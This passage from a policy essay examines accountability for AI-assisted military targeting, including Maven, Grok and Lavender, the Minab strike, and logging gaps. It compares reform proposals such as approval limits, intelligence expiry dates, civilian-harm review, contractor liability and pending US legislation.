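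The Pentagon has been more forthcoming about AI in court. In June 2026, its chief digital and AI officer gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, he stated that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. He described the campaign as a whole, two years after the strikes in Iraq, so the Pentagon may still be unable to say which targets Grok affected.

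### Who reads the log?

A complete record doesn't make anyone answer for a strike. War on the Rocks points out that the review of the 2021 Kabul strike reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The Pentagon didn't punish anyone after that review. In Israel, the military may hold Lavender's scores and thresholds, but the families of the dead can't ask for them.

A log can lead to accountability only if someone outside the command that ordered the strike can read it and act on it. That reviewer also needs a standard for judging what the log records. If the rule was "check the flag" and the log shows that the analyst did so, the reviewer will clear her even if the check was pointless.

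Logs also tend to be most detailed about the least powerful people. Software can time every click an analyst makes, but it won't record a general's phone call demanding more targets by morning. Officers in Gaza described this kind of pressure, and Lavender's records would not have captured it. An investigator would need records of orders, quotas and changes to settings as well as clicks. Otherwise, she could trace decisions only to the analyst.

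### Seven proposals

Reformers have suggested several ways to fix these problems, and most have nothing to do with AI in particular.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Equally useful for human-led targeting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A named approver with time and power to refuse | Approval as a formality | Fewer strikes per officer | Yes |
| A limit on approvals per person | Rushed review | More reviewers or fewer strikes | Yes, though people alone rarely produce as many files |
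| Expiry dates on intelligence | Outdated files | Rechecking, and some real targets missed | Yes |
| Independent civilian-harm review | Staff who look only for the enemy | Specialists and delay | Yes |
| Stricter harm thresholds for AI-nominated targets | Many more strikes that each pass the test | Some lawful targets | No, by design |
| Contractor liability | Sellers who hide known faults | Higher prices and disputes over blame | Only where a contractor's product is involved |
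| Published investigations | Findings that stay secret | Possible exposure of sources and methods | Yes |

That pattern supports Lawfare's argument that the main problem at Minab was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not its use of AI.

### An approver who can refuse

Schiff's bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. It defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain with command authority over the system. Read literally, this definition could make one admiral accountable for an entire campaign. Naming someone so senior would make it harder to blame the analyst, but an admiral can't personally examine 1,000 targets in a day.

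Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approver also needs enough time and information, and must be able to refuse without damaging their career. The bills don't set a minimum for any of these. An army could at least record how often each approver refuses. If an approver refuses none of 500 files, someone should check whether excellent staff work explains it.

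A limit on approvals would give the named person time. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, which is true only if one person makes every decision in turn. Twenty officers working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each. At half an hour per file, 42 officers could review 1,000 files in a 12-hour shift. A force that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day can probably staff 42 reviewers, although it would need time to train them. They would still miss errors that aren't visible in the file, such as a wrong label in the database they all used.

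### Old files and missing specialists

Expiry dates deal with that label more directly. Before the Minab strike, commanders could bypass a warning about old intelligence. With expiry dates, a building with an expired file would drop off the target list until someone looked at it again. An emergency override could require a name and a written reason.

If 400 of 1,000 files have expired and each takes half an hour to recheck, the staff will need another 200 hours, and some real bases will not be struck on the first day. Tired staff may also renew a file's date without opening the images. Software could do part of the rechecking, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest using public services such as Google Maps for it.

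Independent reviewers would look for civilian harm that the targeting staff don't look for. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026, after deep cuts to the staff. That month Admiral Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation, from a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in Iran, though Israel may be responsible for some of them.

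Kelly's bill would require a civilian-harm office by law, so a defense secretary couldn't simply close it. But the secretary would choose its head, which would leave the office independent of commanders but not of the secretary. Just Security adds that the bill doesn't connect this office to its rules on AI.

Reviewers could use AI themselves. Palantir, which sells the Target Workbench program, says the program can scan reports and other data for signs of civilians near a target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Just Security argues in another article that military spending on AI favours speed and lethality, and that tools for protecting civilians remain underfunded.

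### Stricter limits for targets that a program nominates

The Iraq case shows a practical problem with the stricter proportionality rule that Shereshevsky and Shany consider for strikes that use decision support. An army can't apply that rule if it can't tell whether AI contributed to a strike. It is also hard to explain to a family why the army could accept more deaths among them because a person, rather than AI, had found the target. A stricter limit for every strike would avoid both problems, but it would also rule out more targets that are now lawful.

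Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate were no higher than that of people doing similar work. This test might be most useful for making the Pentagon measure how often people choose the wrong target.

### Making the seller pay

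Making contractors liable would give them a reason to test their software on buildings such as shelters and to report faults. American law currently protects them heavily. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims because they arose from combat.

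Congress could change this, but under broad liability, companies would charge for the risk or refuse the work, and commanders would have someone else to blame. A narrower rule seems better. A company would pay if it hid a known fault or failed to keep the records it promised, but not for errors caused by the Pentagon's old data.

The politics are unfavourable to making AI-assisted targeting answerable. Dozens of defence companies focused on AI spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up over 60% in a year, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026). President Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and cooperate with it on the reply, when Congress asks about their government work. That could make it harder for Congress to obtain a company's logs.

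### Publishing the findings

Publication is the easiest of these reforms, since an investigator has usually written the report already. The redacted report on the Kunduz hospital strike shows that the Pentagon can publish findings without revealing everything. A fixed deadline, with a separate official to approve any redactions, would have prevented the Minab report from being delayed until an election.

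But publication can make witnesses less candid, especially if they expect punishment. Kelly's bill would create a repository of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which someone stopped a strike after a program chose the wrong target. American aviation gets such reports partly by waiving penalties for many of the honest mistakes people report. An army that did the same might learn more from its mistakes but punish fewer people, so it would still need separate investigators for possible crimes. The repository's briefings to Congress would be classified, so they would not inform victims' families.

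### Would slower review cost soldiers' lives?

Requiring a review before each strike would sometimes lead to deaths. Suppose a drone crew spots one of the launchers that have been firing at a river crossing. The launcher will drive away in ten minutes, and the review takes thirty. It escapes and kills six soldiers the next morning. There will probably be no inquiry into the review, because nobody will connect it with the deaths.

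*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for urgent attention to AI targeting but accepts that there is a serious case for military AI because it can process information faster than any human team. Commanders also fear losing to an enemy that reviews less. War on the Rocks calls this reasoning incomplete rather than wrong, since even a lawful strike can split a coalition, anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, or deprive an army of the local people who supply its intelligence.

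It gives the example of an enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, who is about to leave a compound near an important cultural site. He is also in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. British doctrine has a legal adviser to say whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser to say whether it would be wise. Software that finds the commander sooner doesn't determine whether killing him would be wise.

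These strategic harms are harder to prove than the harm from a missed launcher, and the example is hypothetical. But the objection about speed is strong only for targets that move or are about to fire. An army could have a fast procedure for those and a slower one for buildings. Officers would be tempted to call everything urgent, much as Colonel Klein did to get his aircraft at Kunduz. To counter this, the army could require a written reason for each urgent strike and review every such strike afterwards.

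War on the Rocks also proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, as fast as the targeting software produces them. This could improve review without slowing it much. In Minab, however, a second AI using the same database would also have classified the school as a military site. To catch the error, it would have needed a different source, such as a current map.

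### The rules in December 2026

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published in June. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define them. Because it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it leaves software that only recommends targets largely uncovered.

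Congress may narrow that gap through the annual defence authorization act. Last year's act ordered a standard framework for assessing the military's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate committee's draft of the new act goes much further and would require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", records of target selection, and an incident repository. The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

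The House version would order an update of the directive to cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, which would clearly include Maven. Neither the House nor the Senate proposals address the pace of strikes, and none of the Senate bills requires a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm, according to Just Security.

None of this was law in early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's stalled that month when a motion to begin debate failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Negotiations on a compromise were in their final stage on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and it must start again under Democratic majorities.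 Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind much of the Senate's AI text, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

International rules are weaker. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A follow-up resolution a year later led to informal exchanges among states in June 2026. Neither resolution binds states or requires armies to keep logs. At the time of those exchanges, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that protection for civilians could decline as states came to substitute probabilities for legal judgment.

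There is more support for a treaty, but mainly for one covering autonomous weapons. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, counts 130 governments in favour of a binding instrument. Such a treaty could leave out software like Maven, because a person still approves each strike.
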